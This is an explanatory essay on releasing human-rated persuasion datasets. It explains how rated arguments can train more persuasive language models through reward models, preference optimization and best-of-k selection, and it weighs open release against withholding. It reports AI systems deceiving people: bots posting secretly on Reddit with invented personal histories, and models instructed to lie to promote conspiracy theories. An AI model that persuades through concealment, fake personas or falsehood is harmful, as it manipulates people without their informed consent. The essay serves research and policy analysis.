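# Releasing persuasion datasets and human-rated arguments: research value and the risk of training more persuasive AI

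## How rated arguments become a training signal

The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can write arguments that change what people say they believe. To measure this ability, researchers ask participants how much they agree with a claim, have them read an argument for it or discuss it with a model, and then ask again. These experiments produce persuasion datasets, which are collections of arguments or conversations with some record of how much each one persuaded people.

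At the end of the study, the team has to decide what to publish. Other researchers need the data to check the findings. But a record of which arguments worked and which failed is also very close to the input that standard methods for training language models require, so a developer can use it to train a more persuasive model. How much the developer gains depends on which parts of the study the team releases and what kind of scores they include.

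### What a team can publish

A persuasion study can produce seven things, most of which can be published separately. The arguments are the texts that participants read. The ratings are the scores attached to those texts, and without them the arguments are only short essays. If participants talked with a model, the study also has conversation logs. These contain the full text of each exchange, including participants' objections, the model's answers to them, and anything participants revealed about themselves.

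Participant profiles record who the readers were. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a British study with 76,977 participants, collected each person's initial attitude, their reasons in their own words, and nine further items such as age, ideology and party. Profiles matter because an argument that persuades one reader may not persuade another. UC Santa Cruz's *The Persuasion and Personality Corpus* comes from experiments that tested whether emotional arguments work better on some personalities and factual arguments on others. A profile can also describe the persuader. The dataset for *Analyzing Persuasion Strategies of Debaters on Social Media* covers 3,801 people who argue on Reddit. It is available as a minimal file with only their comments and persuasiveness, or as a full file with every other data point about each debater.

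The prompts that told the model how to argue are the easiest item to reuse, since anyone can paste one into a chatbot without training anything. Studies often compare several prompts and identify the one that produced the largest attitude change. Hackenburg's team compared eight, and the most persuasive one asked for facts and evidence. Analysis code turns ratings into published averages, so it is of little use to a would-be persuader unless it includes the scripts for training a model.

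The last item is a reward model, which only some teams train. It reads a text and predicts a score, in this case how persuasive a reply will be. Anyone who has the model can score new arguments without seeing the ratings it was trained on, so publishing it gives others much of the ratings' value for training. A team may be unable to publish its reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, trained theirs through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not give customers the model's weights (the numbers that make up a model).

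### Three kinds of score

The simplest way to score an argument is to ask people how convincing it seems. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) introduced a dataset of 2,697 pairs of short texts, and for each pair three annotators judged which text used more persuasive language and by how much. Such scores are easy to collect because an annotator needs no opinion on the topic and reads each text only once. But they don't measure whether anybody changed their mind. A committed vegetarian may find a case for eating meat very well made and remain a vegetarian. Annotators may also reward what they think persuasive writing looks like, which may not be what persuades them.

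Reddit's forum Change My View provides a different score. Users post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers with the character Δ, a "delta", and explains what changed. For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected about 20,600 of these discussions from January 2013 to August 2015. They matched successful lines of argument with unsuccessful ones from the same discussion, choosing those whose opening replies shared the most vocabulary, which gave 4,263 pairs. The arguments come from ordinary use of the forum, and the pairs are already in the form that several training methods need.

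However, a delta is a yes-or-no mark from one person. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, call it idiosyncratic and expect it to miss smaller shifts. It also lumps together posters who abandoned their view, revised it or only conceded a good point. The users have all chosen good-faith debate, unlike most targets of persuasion. Deltas also partly reflect things other than the quality of the argument. Tan and colleagues found that where at least ten people challenged a post, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. Length alone identified the winning opening reply about 60% of the time. They claim no causal explanation for these patterns, but a model trained on deltas could easily learn to write at length.

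Measured attitude change is the difference between how much a person says they agree with a claim before and after reading a text or having a conversation. It comes closest to the ordinary meaning of persuasion, which is why Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, use it instead of asking participants whether a text is convincing. But it relies on self-reports made a few minutes apart. Some participants may report a shift because they think the researchers want one, and others may stay close to their first answer because they have just given it. People who already agree completely cannot move up, so Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Index*, exclude participants with extreme starting attitudes from their analysis. Before-and-after ratings also don't measure behaviour. One older dataset, Persuasion for Good,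 records how much money each participant gave to charity after a conversation, but it has only 1,017 conversations, and few political or social questions involve a donation.

### Anthropic's 2024 dataset

In April 2024, the AI company Anthropic released a dataset of measured attitude change alongside *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, a study by Esin Durmus and colleagues. The team chose 28 topics on which they expected people to have few settled views, such as content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. Each topic had a supporting and an opposing claim, for a total of 56. For every claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Five of Anthropic's models wrote arguments of the same length under four different prompts, one of which allowed the model to make up facts and sources.

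Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 ("completely oppose") to 7 ("completely support"), then read one argument in favour of it and rated the claim again. Three readers did this for each argument, and the argument's score is the average change in their ratings. Most readers either gave the same rating both times or raised it by one point.

In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) report that the dataset has 3,939 rows. Each row holds a claim, an argument, and one reader's initial and final ratings, in columns that Dalmiere and colleagues list as *claim*, *argument*, *rating_initial* and *rating_final*. The design has three human arguments and twenty model arguments for each of 56 claims, or 1,288 arguments, and three readers per argument would give 3,864 rows. The other 75 probably belong to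 a control condition, in which readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and on average hardly changed their ratings.

This is a small amount of text by the standards of language-model training, roughly 320,000 words, or three or four novels. Pairing the arguments produces more training examples. The 23 arguments for each claim form 253 pairs, so the 56 claims yield 14,168 possible comparisons. But every argument appears in 22 of these, so they carry far less information than 14,168 independent comparisons would.

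### Three routes to a more persuasive model

The most direct use of a persuasion dataset is to have a model copy it. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a model that can already write and trains it further to imitate chosen examples. Given a claim x, the model assigns a probability π to each successive word y_t of the example argument (strictly, to each word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model so as to reduce

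−Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

and texts like the examples become more likely as this sum falls. Hackenburg and colleagues chose their examples by result, and took roughly 9,000 of the conversations that had moved participants most. Dalmiere and colleagues used the claims and arguments from Anthropic's dataset, and they describe no selection by rating at this stage. For a team deciding what to publish, this is an awkward detail. Holding back the ratings does not rule out imitation, although it does prevent anyone from picking out the best arguments by their measured effect.

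A reward model learns from the arguments that failed as well as those that succeeded, while imitation uses only the successful ones. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on training from human feedback, describes training a reward model as the more data-efficient way to use a set of text pairs, because the model generalizes people's preferences to a wider range of texts than the ones they compared.

The usual input is a set of preference pairs, each of which holds two arguments for the same claim, with one marked as more persuasive. Anthropic's rows contain everything needed to make them. Dalmiere and colleagues subtracted the initial rating from the final one in every row, looked for two rows with the same claim and different arguments, and kept the two as a pair if their scores differed by more than 2 points. The argument with the higher score became the winner and the other the loser. (They used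 the pairs for preference optimization, which comes below, but a reward model takes the same input.)

The reward model reads both arguments and gives each a number, r_w for the winner and r_l for the loser. At first the numbers mean nothing. To connect them with people's choices, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which sets the probability that the first argument beats the second at

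e^(r_w) / (e^(r_w) + e^(r_l)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l).

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. In the words of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper in which OpenAI set out the method for its InstructGPT models, that difference "represents the log odds" that a human labeler prefers one response to the other. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows, this comes to the same thing as minimizing, over all the pairs, the average of the loss

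−log σ(r_w − r_l).

Suppose one argument moves its reader from 3 to 6 on the seven-point scale, and another argument for the same claim leaves its reader at 3. The first produces a shift of 3 and the second a shift of 0, so the first is the winner. Suppose also that a half-trained reward model scores the winner 1.0 and the loser 0.2. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives the actual winner a 69% chance of winning. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the model's two scores were swapped, it would give the winner only a 31% chance, and the loss would be 1.17. Each training step raises r_w a little relative to r_l, and raises it more when the prediction was further off. Over thousands of pairs, the scores come to reflect whatever features winning arguments tend to share.

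The loss does not depend on the size of the shift. Once a pair is in the training set, a winner that moved its reader by three points counts as much as one that moved its reader by six. A developer can avoid this by training the reward model to predict the attitude change directly instead of using pairs. Hackenburg and colleagues did something close to this with 56,283 conversations. Their reward model uses the conversation up to a given point to predict how far the participant's belief will change.

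One way to use a finished reward model is best-of-k selection, in which a language model drafts k candidate replies and the system sends the one that the reward model scores highest. Hackenburg's team used 12 candidates in one study and 20 in another. This method leaves the writing model unchanged, so it also works with commercial models whose weights the developer cannot modify. If the persuasiveness of the candidates followed a bell curve and the reward model judged them perfectly, the best of 12 would lie about 1.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 about 1.9. A less accurate reward model yields a proportionally smaller gain, and the gain is also small when the drafts are all similar.

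The other way is reinforcement learning. The language model repeatedly writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model's weights towards replies with high scores. If the reward model is reasonably accurate, the language model then writes more persuasively by default, even without the reward model. The score does not have to come from people. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), small models learned to persuade by reinforcement learning with another language model as the listener.

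Preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs directly. The trick is to let the model's own probabilities play the part of the score. For each argument y the method computes

h(y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x),

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. A positive h means that the model has become more likely to write y than it used to be. Training then widens the gap h(winner) − h(loser). In the variant that Dalmiere's team used, identity preference optimization, the loss is the squared distance between this gap and a fixed target, so the push stops once the gap is wide enough. That is a sensible precaution when some of the pairs name the wrong winner.

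The routes depend on the data in different ways. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025), which reports on a negotiation model and a purpose-built set of 6,632 preference samples, describes imitation as simple and stable but limited by the quality of its examples. It describes preference optimization as similarly limited, since improvement comes mainly from better pairs, and reinforcement learning as having a higher ceiling, because the model can go beyond its starting examples. Results on people are less consistent. Hackenburg's team got a clear gain from the reward model and none from imitation, while Dalmiere's got a gain from imitation and no detectable further gain from preference optimization.

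### Why the labels are noisy

All of this assumes that the winner in a pair is the more persuasive argument, which is often false when each argument has few readers. People disagree about texts even in much easier tasks. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, reported significant disagreement between labelers who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent. Measuring attitude change is harder still, because each reader reports on their own mind and so they are not all measuring the same thing.

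Anthropic's study had 3,832 participants for its 3,939 rows, so almost every row comes from a different person. One argument may therefore score higher than another because of who read it rather than what it said. For example, someone who starts at 3 can rise by four points, but someone who starts at 6 can rise by only one, whatever they read.

A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. Suppose that readers' shifts scatter around an argument's true average effect with a standard deviation of 1 point. This is a guess, but a plausible one for a scale on which most people move by 0 or 1. The average of three readers then has a standard error of 1/√3, or 0.58 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.82. Suppose also that one argument truly moves people half a point more than another, a large advantage on this scale. If the scatter is roughly bell-shaped,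 the chance of ranking the two correctly is as follows.

| Readers per argument | Chance that the better argument scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 30 | 97% |

Dalmiere and colleagues' pairs belong in the first row of the table because each compares one reader's shift with another's. Their rule that scores must differ by more than 2 points helps by excluding pairs with similar scores, but it also favours pairs in which one reader happened to be unusually easy to persuade.

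Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. Gong and colleagues tried to predict persuasion from the text of an argument in four public datasets, and all their methods did worst on Anthropic's. By their figures, about a third of the cases in that dataset counted as persuaded, so always answering "not persuaded" would have been right about two-thirds of the time. Their most accurate method was right 54% of the time, though the comparison is a little unfair because they were not tuning for accuracy alone. On a dataset of judged convincingness, the same methods reached between 69% and 86%. Noisy labels would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the text of an argument had little to do with whether a given reader's view shifts. The two explanations are hard to tell apart with only three readers per argument.

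Random errors in the ratings mostly cancel out when there are enough examples, even if each example has only one reader, so noise is not a safeguard. Each of the 56,283 conversations behind the reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues records one participant's reaction. A single label is no better than one in Anthropic's data, but there are about fourteen times as many. Systematic errors, such as the advantage of long replies on Change My View, do carry over into the trained model however much data there is.

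## The case for open release

The main argument for open release is that it lets outsiders check persuasion data for errors, which can mislead readers as well as models. If a research team screens its participants inconsistently or merges two files badly, the published averages rarely show the mistake, and outsiders need the underlying data to find it. Open release also provides examples of AI persuasion, which people need if they want to detect or resist it. Without public data, only AI companies, governments and a few well-funded laboratories could say how persuasive models have become.

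### Anthropic's reasons for publishing

Much of the field's data is already public. Researchers can download the Change My View discussions, the charity conversations from Persuasion for Good, the everyday persuasion dialogues in DailyPersuasion, and data from a 2024 study by Salvi and colleagues in which people debated a language model.

Anthropic released its claims, arguments and persuasiveness scores for others to "analyze, critique, and build on", noting that there was little research on how persuasiveness changes as models grow. It described persuasion as a general skill, which companies use to sell products, healthcare providers to encourage healthier habits and politicians to win votes. It therefore argued that a model's persuasiveness gives some idea of how well the model matches people in an important domain, and perhaps of how useful it would be for disinformation.

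The invitation to critique matters because Anthropic was testing its own products. It found that each generation of its models was more persuasive than the last, and that arguments by Claude 3 Opus, its best model at the time, were not significantly less persuasive than those written by people. A company has a stake in such a result, though it isn't obvious which result it would prefer, since a persuasive model may impress customers and alarm regulators. Readers who have the ratings can redo the comparison themselves.

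Anthropic also tried to replace its human raters with models, and failed. The models' scores did not correlate well with people's, perhaps because the models favoured their own arguments or agreed too readily with whatever they read. So, at least in 2024, human ratings had no cheap substitute, and a university group that could not afford to recruit thousands of people had to use ratings collected by others. The same is true of anyone who wants ratings to train a persuasive model. Anthropic's discussion of ethics covers its rules against misusing Claude and the dangers of testing disinformation on the public, but not the possibility that someone might train another model on the data.

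### The DebunkBot correction

DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories, clearly shows how open data works as a check. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers discussed their theories with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

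Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. An AI model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then talked with the AI, which argued against the theory or, in the control group, discussed something unrelated. Afterwards they rated the statement again.

Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had usually produced modest effects, so the result attracted a lot of attention. The New York Times, the Washington Post and the Atlantic all covered it, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In February 2026 the article won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, the journal where it appeared. The authors had put their data on the public repository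 Dryad two weeks before publication, as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024).

In June 2026, Science issued an expression of concern about a 2024 research article. Journals use these notices to warn readers of possible problems while they investigate. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the manuscript and the published analysis code used different criteria to screen participants, and that a code-merging error added extra, spliced rows to the public dataset. These faults made some of the article's figures hard to reproduce from the public files.

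Neither Phelan nor Retraction Watch names the person who first noticed this. Retraction Watch credits the authors with finding the inconsistencies, but according to the official notice, they were "made aware" of problems and then investigated. Thomas Costello, the lead author, said he was grateful that "these issues were surfaced". Most likely, someone outside the team tried to recompute the article's figures from the public files, could not, and told the authors, who then traced the causes. A user of PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers, had questioned the article soon after it came out, but the journal told Retraction Watch that this comment was unrelated.

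Costello and colleagues posted a corrected archive on 29 September 2026. After screening, they now have 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, or 2,094 altogether. Their revised abstract refers to 2,044 believers with complete ratings from before and after the conversation, while the original referred to 2,190 believers. That is 146 fewer people, or about 7%, although the two figures may not count quite the same thing. The corrected results on people's intentions to protest come from only one of the second experiment's two survey waves.

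The revised abstract still reports a reduction of about 20%, which was present after two months and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The authors told Science that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, but the journal was still evaluating them in June.

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the original results in two independent experiments. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who ran the original study, also repeated the work in two experiments with 2,193 participants, reported in *Just the Facts* (2026). Average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second, where belief in a control group changed by only 1.4 points. These reductions, about 14% and 18%, are a little under the original figure.

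In the new paper, Costello and colleagues reuse the 2024 data to test whether people who trust AI are easier to persuade, and they include 753 participants from the first of the old experiments. The corrected archive has only 748 after screening, so the two analyses cannot have used the same sample. The difference of five people will not change the conclusion and may have a simple explanation, but readers can ask about a discrepancy like this only when researchers publish their counts.

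### What the check required

A reader can find both faults without reading any conversations. They need the article, the analysis code and a table with one row per participant to see that the screening rules differ. The spliced rows should be visible in the table alone.

The corrected archive that Costello and colleagues posted on Dryad has a main table with 54 variables for each of the 2,094 participants, and another that tracks each response through screening. It leaves out free text, timestamps, locations and detailed combinations of demographic traits. The archive is 0.3 megabytes, compared with 71 for the 2024 version, which is still public. To repeat every analysis, readers need a larger package on another repository, Zenodo, which has the code and the files for reconstructing the surveys.

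Text matters more for judging whether the screening was right. The study covers only people whose written answer described a conspiracy theory, and a language model decided which answers did. Costello and colleagues used the same procedure in their new experiments, and in the first of them it removed 1,828 of the 3,988 people who started, far more than any other criterion. In the second, they gave the classifier a more inclusive instruction, and it removed 296 of 2,082. The classifier agrees well with human judges (0.80 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), but a step that can remove almost half the sample deserves an independent check. Outsiders who have only the tables can check whether the researchers applied the classifier's decisions consistently, but they need the text to check whether those decisions were sensible.

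This text is what participants wrote before the conversation began. It contains none of the AI's arguments, which a developer would want for training a persuasive AI. So the DebunkBot case gives strong support for publishing participant-level ratings and code, some support for publishing participants' descriptions of their beliefs, and hardly any for publishing the conversations.

Brodeur (2026) describes a larger sample of such checks, consisting of reanalyses of work published under mandatory data and code sharing policies. More than 85% of the claims were computationally reproducible, meaning that the original data and code produced the published numbers. Up to one claim in seven was not, and without the shared files nobody would know which ones. When the reanalysts varied the methods, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. Brodeur found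 no correlation between robustness and data availability, so sharing data may help readers find weak results without making researchers less likely to produce them.

### Who gets to check

Nyhan drew a different lesson from the DebunkBot case, telling Retraction Watch that journals should fully replicate an article's results from the authors' data and code before accepting it. A journal could do that in confidence, so his proposal would provide much of the checking without public release. It would probably also have caught the DebunkBot faults earlier. The data had been public for about twenty months before the authors reported the problems to Science in May 2026, and the prize was awarded during that time. But a journal checks an article once, using the questions its reviewers think of, while public data remains available to people who think of other questions later.

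Authors can also share data on request, which lets them choose who sees it. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined data from the website where anyone can argue with DebunkBot. Dollman got access after meeting Costello, who was visiting Stony Brook University for a panel. After the conversation, 61% of the visitors in the analysis were less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% were more certain. The site had no control group and its users were mostly highly educated Democrats, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments, though it adds a kind of participant that was rare in the paid samples. A researcher who had never met the authors, or whom they thought hostile, might have found the data harder to get.

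The argument about access is stronger when the institution that measures persuasion also builds or regulates the models. If Anthropic had published only averages, the public would have had to take its word for how persuasive its models were. Instead, outside teams can work with the ratings themselves. Gong and colleagues, for example, found the ratings hard to predict, which Anthropic's averages do not show. But the same data can also be used to train more persuasive models, as Dalmiere and colleagues did. They did so openly and for research, but critics of open release worry about this use.

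When a team withholds its conversation logs, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their British study, outsiders have to rely on the team's account of what the AI told people.

### Defensive uses

Conversation text is most useful for finding out why AI persuasion works, and so what a defence should look for. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues changed one feature of the DebunkBot conversation at a time. They told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or had the AI write about half as much. None of these changes made a detectable difference, although the experiment could have missed a moderate one. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. In the second experiment, a single message tailored to the participant had about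 79% of the full conversation's effect.

The researchers then had a language model rate the AI's opening messages on 16 strategies, which they combined into five groups. They could not have done this analysis with the participants' ratings alone. Messages that scored one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence were associated with a further fall in belief of about 4.9 points, compared with 3.2 points for citing sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. These are only associations, because messages with more evidence may also differ in other ways. Together with the experiment, though, they suggest that someone monitoring a chatbot for persuasion should pay more attention to its factual claims than to its tone.

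The same research group has tested whether the method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants rated the models that promoted the theory as more informative. The experiments also identified some defences. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later correction reversed the effect on participants who had already heard the false case. A company that runs a chatbot could adopt the accuracy instruction at almost no cost, but the instruction would not help against a chatbot whose operator wants it to lie.

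Detecting persuasive text automatically has gone less well. A detector needs examples of arguments that did and did not persuade people, which public datasets supply. But the methods Gong and colleagues tried on Anthropic's data were far too inaccurate to detect persuasion on a real platform. These methods were better at predicting how convincing people judged an argument to be, so a detector of this kind could flag text that sounds persuasive but would probably miss plain writing that changes minds.

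Conversation logs allow a finer approach, because they show where a person might have started to give way. A platform could in principle use a reward model like Hackenburg and colleagues' to warn users or moderators instead of to choose replies. Another option is a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input instead of its text. A probe takes little compute to run during a conversation, but training it also requires logs with known outcomes. In both cases, defenders and persuaders want the same data, and either can use a good predictor of persuasion.

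### Licences and people who ignore them

Publishers of persuasion data can attach conditions to its use, but a person who intends misuse has little reason to follow them. Costello and colleagues attached almost no conditions to the corrected DebunkBot tables, which they released under CC0, a public domain dedication that lets anyone use the data for any purpose without citing it. They ask users not to try to identify participants, but can do little if someone ignores the request.

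A stricter licence, such as one that forbids commercial use, would restrain a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, and probably most universities, but not a propagandist who trains a model in private and publishes only what it writes. Usage policies have a similar gap. Anthropic forbids using Claude for spam, deceptive content, political campaigning or lobbying, and enforces these rules with automated and manual checks. But these checks cover only Claude, so they would not affect someone who trained a different model on Anthropic's arguments.

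Supporters of open release can concede all this and reply that a propagandist does not need the data. Costello and colleagues got several leading models to promote conspiracy theories just by instructing them to. This is a good reply as long as such models are easy to find. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which they also tested, almost entirely refused to argue for conspiracies. If other companies' models start to do the same, people who want to spread false beliefs will have more reason to train their own model, and a public collection of rated arguments will be more useful to them than it is now.

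## The case for withholding data

People who want to withhold persuasion data usually argue in four steps. First, developers can train a model to be more persuasive. Second, they lack a record of what persuaded real people. Third, anyone with such a record can use it to train a small open model, whose weights are free to download, and no company can then monitor or restrict the result. Fourth, nobody can withdraw the record once it is public. Each step has some evidence behind it but rests on an assumption that may be wrong.

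### From rated arguments to a persuasive model

The best evidence on training comes from the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* reports that further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, compared with up to 27% for better prompts. These are the largest gains, not typical ones, but they show that models can be trained to be more persuasive. They don't show that any particular dataset would be enough to do it.

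Human reactions are scarce mainly because collecting them costs money. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) paid their annotators £12 an hour. At that rate, five minutes from each of the 3,832 participants in Anthropic's study would cost about £3,800, before fees. Ten minutes for each of the 56,283 conversations behind the British reward model would cost about £113,000. A government could easily afford either sum, but a small fraud group might be able to afford only the first. Publishing a small dataset therefore saves a persuader very little money, while publishing a large one could give some persuaders data they couldn't afford to collect.

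Persuaders may also need such data less than supporters of withholding it assume. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies on Change My View. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their draft report, compares three systems. One worked from the user's post alone. Another also received the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from the user's posting history. The third was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. Each system drafted 16 replies to a post, and a language model chose among them in a knockout tournament.

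The plain system earned a delta for 17% of its comments, the personalised one for 18%, and the one fine-tuned on deltas for only 9%. Human commenters earned one for 3%. This doesn't prove the deltas were useless as training data. The plain and personalised systems drew on three models, while the fine-tuned one used only GPT-4o, and the margins of error overlap slightly (12–23% for the plain system, 5–14% for the fine-tuned one). The team also used the deltas only for imitation, not to train a reward model. Still, the plain system outperformed human commenters on a real forum without any persuasion dataset of its own.

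The argument about open models is well supported on one point, since Hackenburg's team found that training can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as the largest commercial ones. But it also rests on the assumption that safeguards on commercial models would otherwise hinder persuaders. Those safeguards did not stop the Zurich team, which used GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside an open model. The team's accounts invented personal histories to support their arguments.

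Once a dataset is released, it cannot be recalled. Researchers still use the Change My View corpus that Tan and colleagues collected for their 2016 paper, and the faulty 2024 version of the DebunkBot archive is still public beside its correction. Some data loses value with age, such as arguments about a passing controversy or arguments written by old models. Records of what persuades people should stay useful longer, because people change more slowly than models do. A team that withholds its data can still publish it later, so it has a reason to wait when the risk is unclear, although errors like those in the DebunkBot data may go unnoticed in the meantime.

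### Is there a patch for a persuadable public?

Even if all four steps hold, defenders can use public data too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program often warn the maker and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these arguments apply to AI.

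"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It considers the same questions for defenders, along with how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. The paper places the attackers who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone", where they can apply the knowledge but not discover it themselves. With persuasion data, this might be a political consultancy or a fraud group that has a competent programmer but can't afford tens of thousands of test conversations. An intelligence service can collect its own data, and someone who can only use a chatbot can't do much with a file of ratings.

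Publishing software flaws often helps defenders because a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Social weaknesses are harder to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise each other by voice, and that habit is too useful to give up.

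Persuasion is even harder to defend against, because people change their minds when they hear what sound like good reasons. If they didn't, they would be immune to propaganda, but also to evidence, and DebunkBot would not have worked on them. Some measures offer partial protection, such as corrections and rules that require chatbots to be accurate, but none removes the vulnerability as a software patch would.

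Some defences don't need persuasion data. According to the Zurich draft, no forum user raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Yet Reddit told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. Reddit's safety teams look for inauthentic accounts, which they can do without knowing which arguments change minds. This defence was far from complete, since the bots still posted 1,783 comments over four months, by The Decoder's count.

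When defenders do want the data, persuaders can probably use it sooner. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) had language models score Change My View comments on eight qualities, such as how interesting or shareable they were, then trained a classifier on the scores to identify which comments had earned a delta. Their best version was right about 82% of the time, and they suggest that such tools could help detect influence campaigns. Labruna and colleagues reached only about 65% on pairs from the same corpus, so the 82% figure may be optimistic.

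Suppose, though, that the classifier is right 82% of the time about both successful and unsuccessful comments, and that 3% of comments earn a delta, as in the Zurich team's human baseline. Out of 1,000 comments, it would flag about 25 of the 30 successful ones and about 175 of the other 970, so only one flagged comment in eight would be persuasive. This would be nearly useless to a moderator, especially as many of the persuasive comments would be honest arguments by ordinary users. But a persuader who drafts many replies and posts only the flagged ones would raise their success rate from 3% to about 12%, if the classifier worked equally well on those drafts. The persuader can tolerate the classifier's errors because discarding a good draft does no harm, whereas a moderator's errors affect real people.

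A published detector can also help an attacker avoid detection. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a model that researchers built to write and recognise fake news. When the researchers filtered Grover's articles through its own detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect, at least until the detector had trained on many of them.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Their reasoning seems to fit persuasion data well, since there is no patch against persuasion and attackers can act quickly. But they deliberately exclude benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress. Their analysis therefore largely omits the main benefit of open persuasion data, which is that outsiders can find mistakes in published results. A research team could accept their whole argument and still decide that outside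 checks are worth the risk.

### What authors write about misuse

Several recent papers on persuasion mention this risk briefly, but it doesn't seem to have affected what their authors released. Labruna and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their work for "optimizing manipulative messaging" and encourage responsible use. They also announce the release of their topic-labelled version of the Change My View corpus under a non-commercial licence. Dönmez and Falenska warn that developers could use their findings to make models more persuasive to particular groups "for harmful purposes". They "advise against such efforts" and link to their code and data. Hoang and colleagues call their predictor a "dual-use dilemma" and ask for caution, safeguards and monitoring, but don't say who should provide them.

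None of these statements estimates uplift, meaning how much the release would add to what a persuader can already do. The uplift was probably very small. Labruna's team sorted a public corpus into four topics. Dönmez and Falenska asked people which reply in each of 100 pairs, one written by a human and one by a model, was more likely to change the original poster's view. Publishing was probably the right decision in both cases. But the same few sentences could accompany a release of 50,000 rated conversations, so readers can't use them to judge whether a release is dangerous.

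Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore whether similar work is already public, or soon will be, and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They would therefore not accept the defence that a release adds very little. The rule is sensible for new human ratings, because many small datasets can add up to a large one. It has less force for new labels on a corpus that has been public for ten years, since the corpus would stay public even if every researcher now withheld new labels.

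The Zurich draft, by contrast, treats the danger of persuasive models as a reason to publish the findings. It warns that malicious actors could use such models to sway public opinion or interfere in elections, and concludes that platforms must build better detection and verification.

### Privacy and consent

Privacy is a separate reason to withhold data, and it may apply to different files. Anthropic's dataset can help train a persuasive model but reveals almost nothing about the people who read its arguments. Someone's account of why they believe a conspiracy theory would be of little use for training such a model, but it might mention their employer, their illness or the town where they live. The corrected DebunkBot archive leaves out free text and locations but keeps the ratings. That protects participants, but it would not be the right choice for a team worried mainly about helping others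 train persuasive models.

Deleting names and demographic columns does not make text anonymous. The Zurich team's software guessed five personal traits, including ethnicity and political orientation, from up to 100 of a user's past posts and comments. A log of one conversation is shorter, but a person explaining their politics to a chatbot may state such traits outright.

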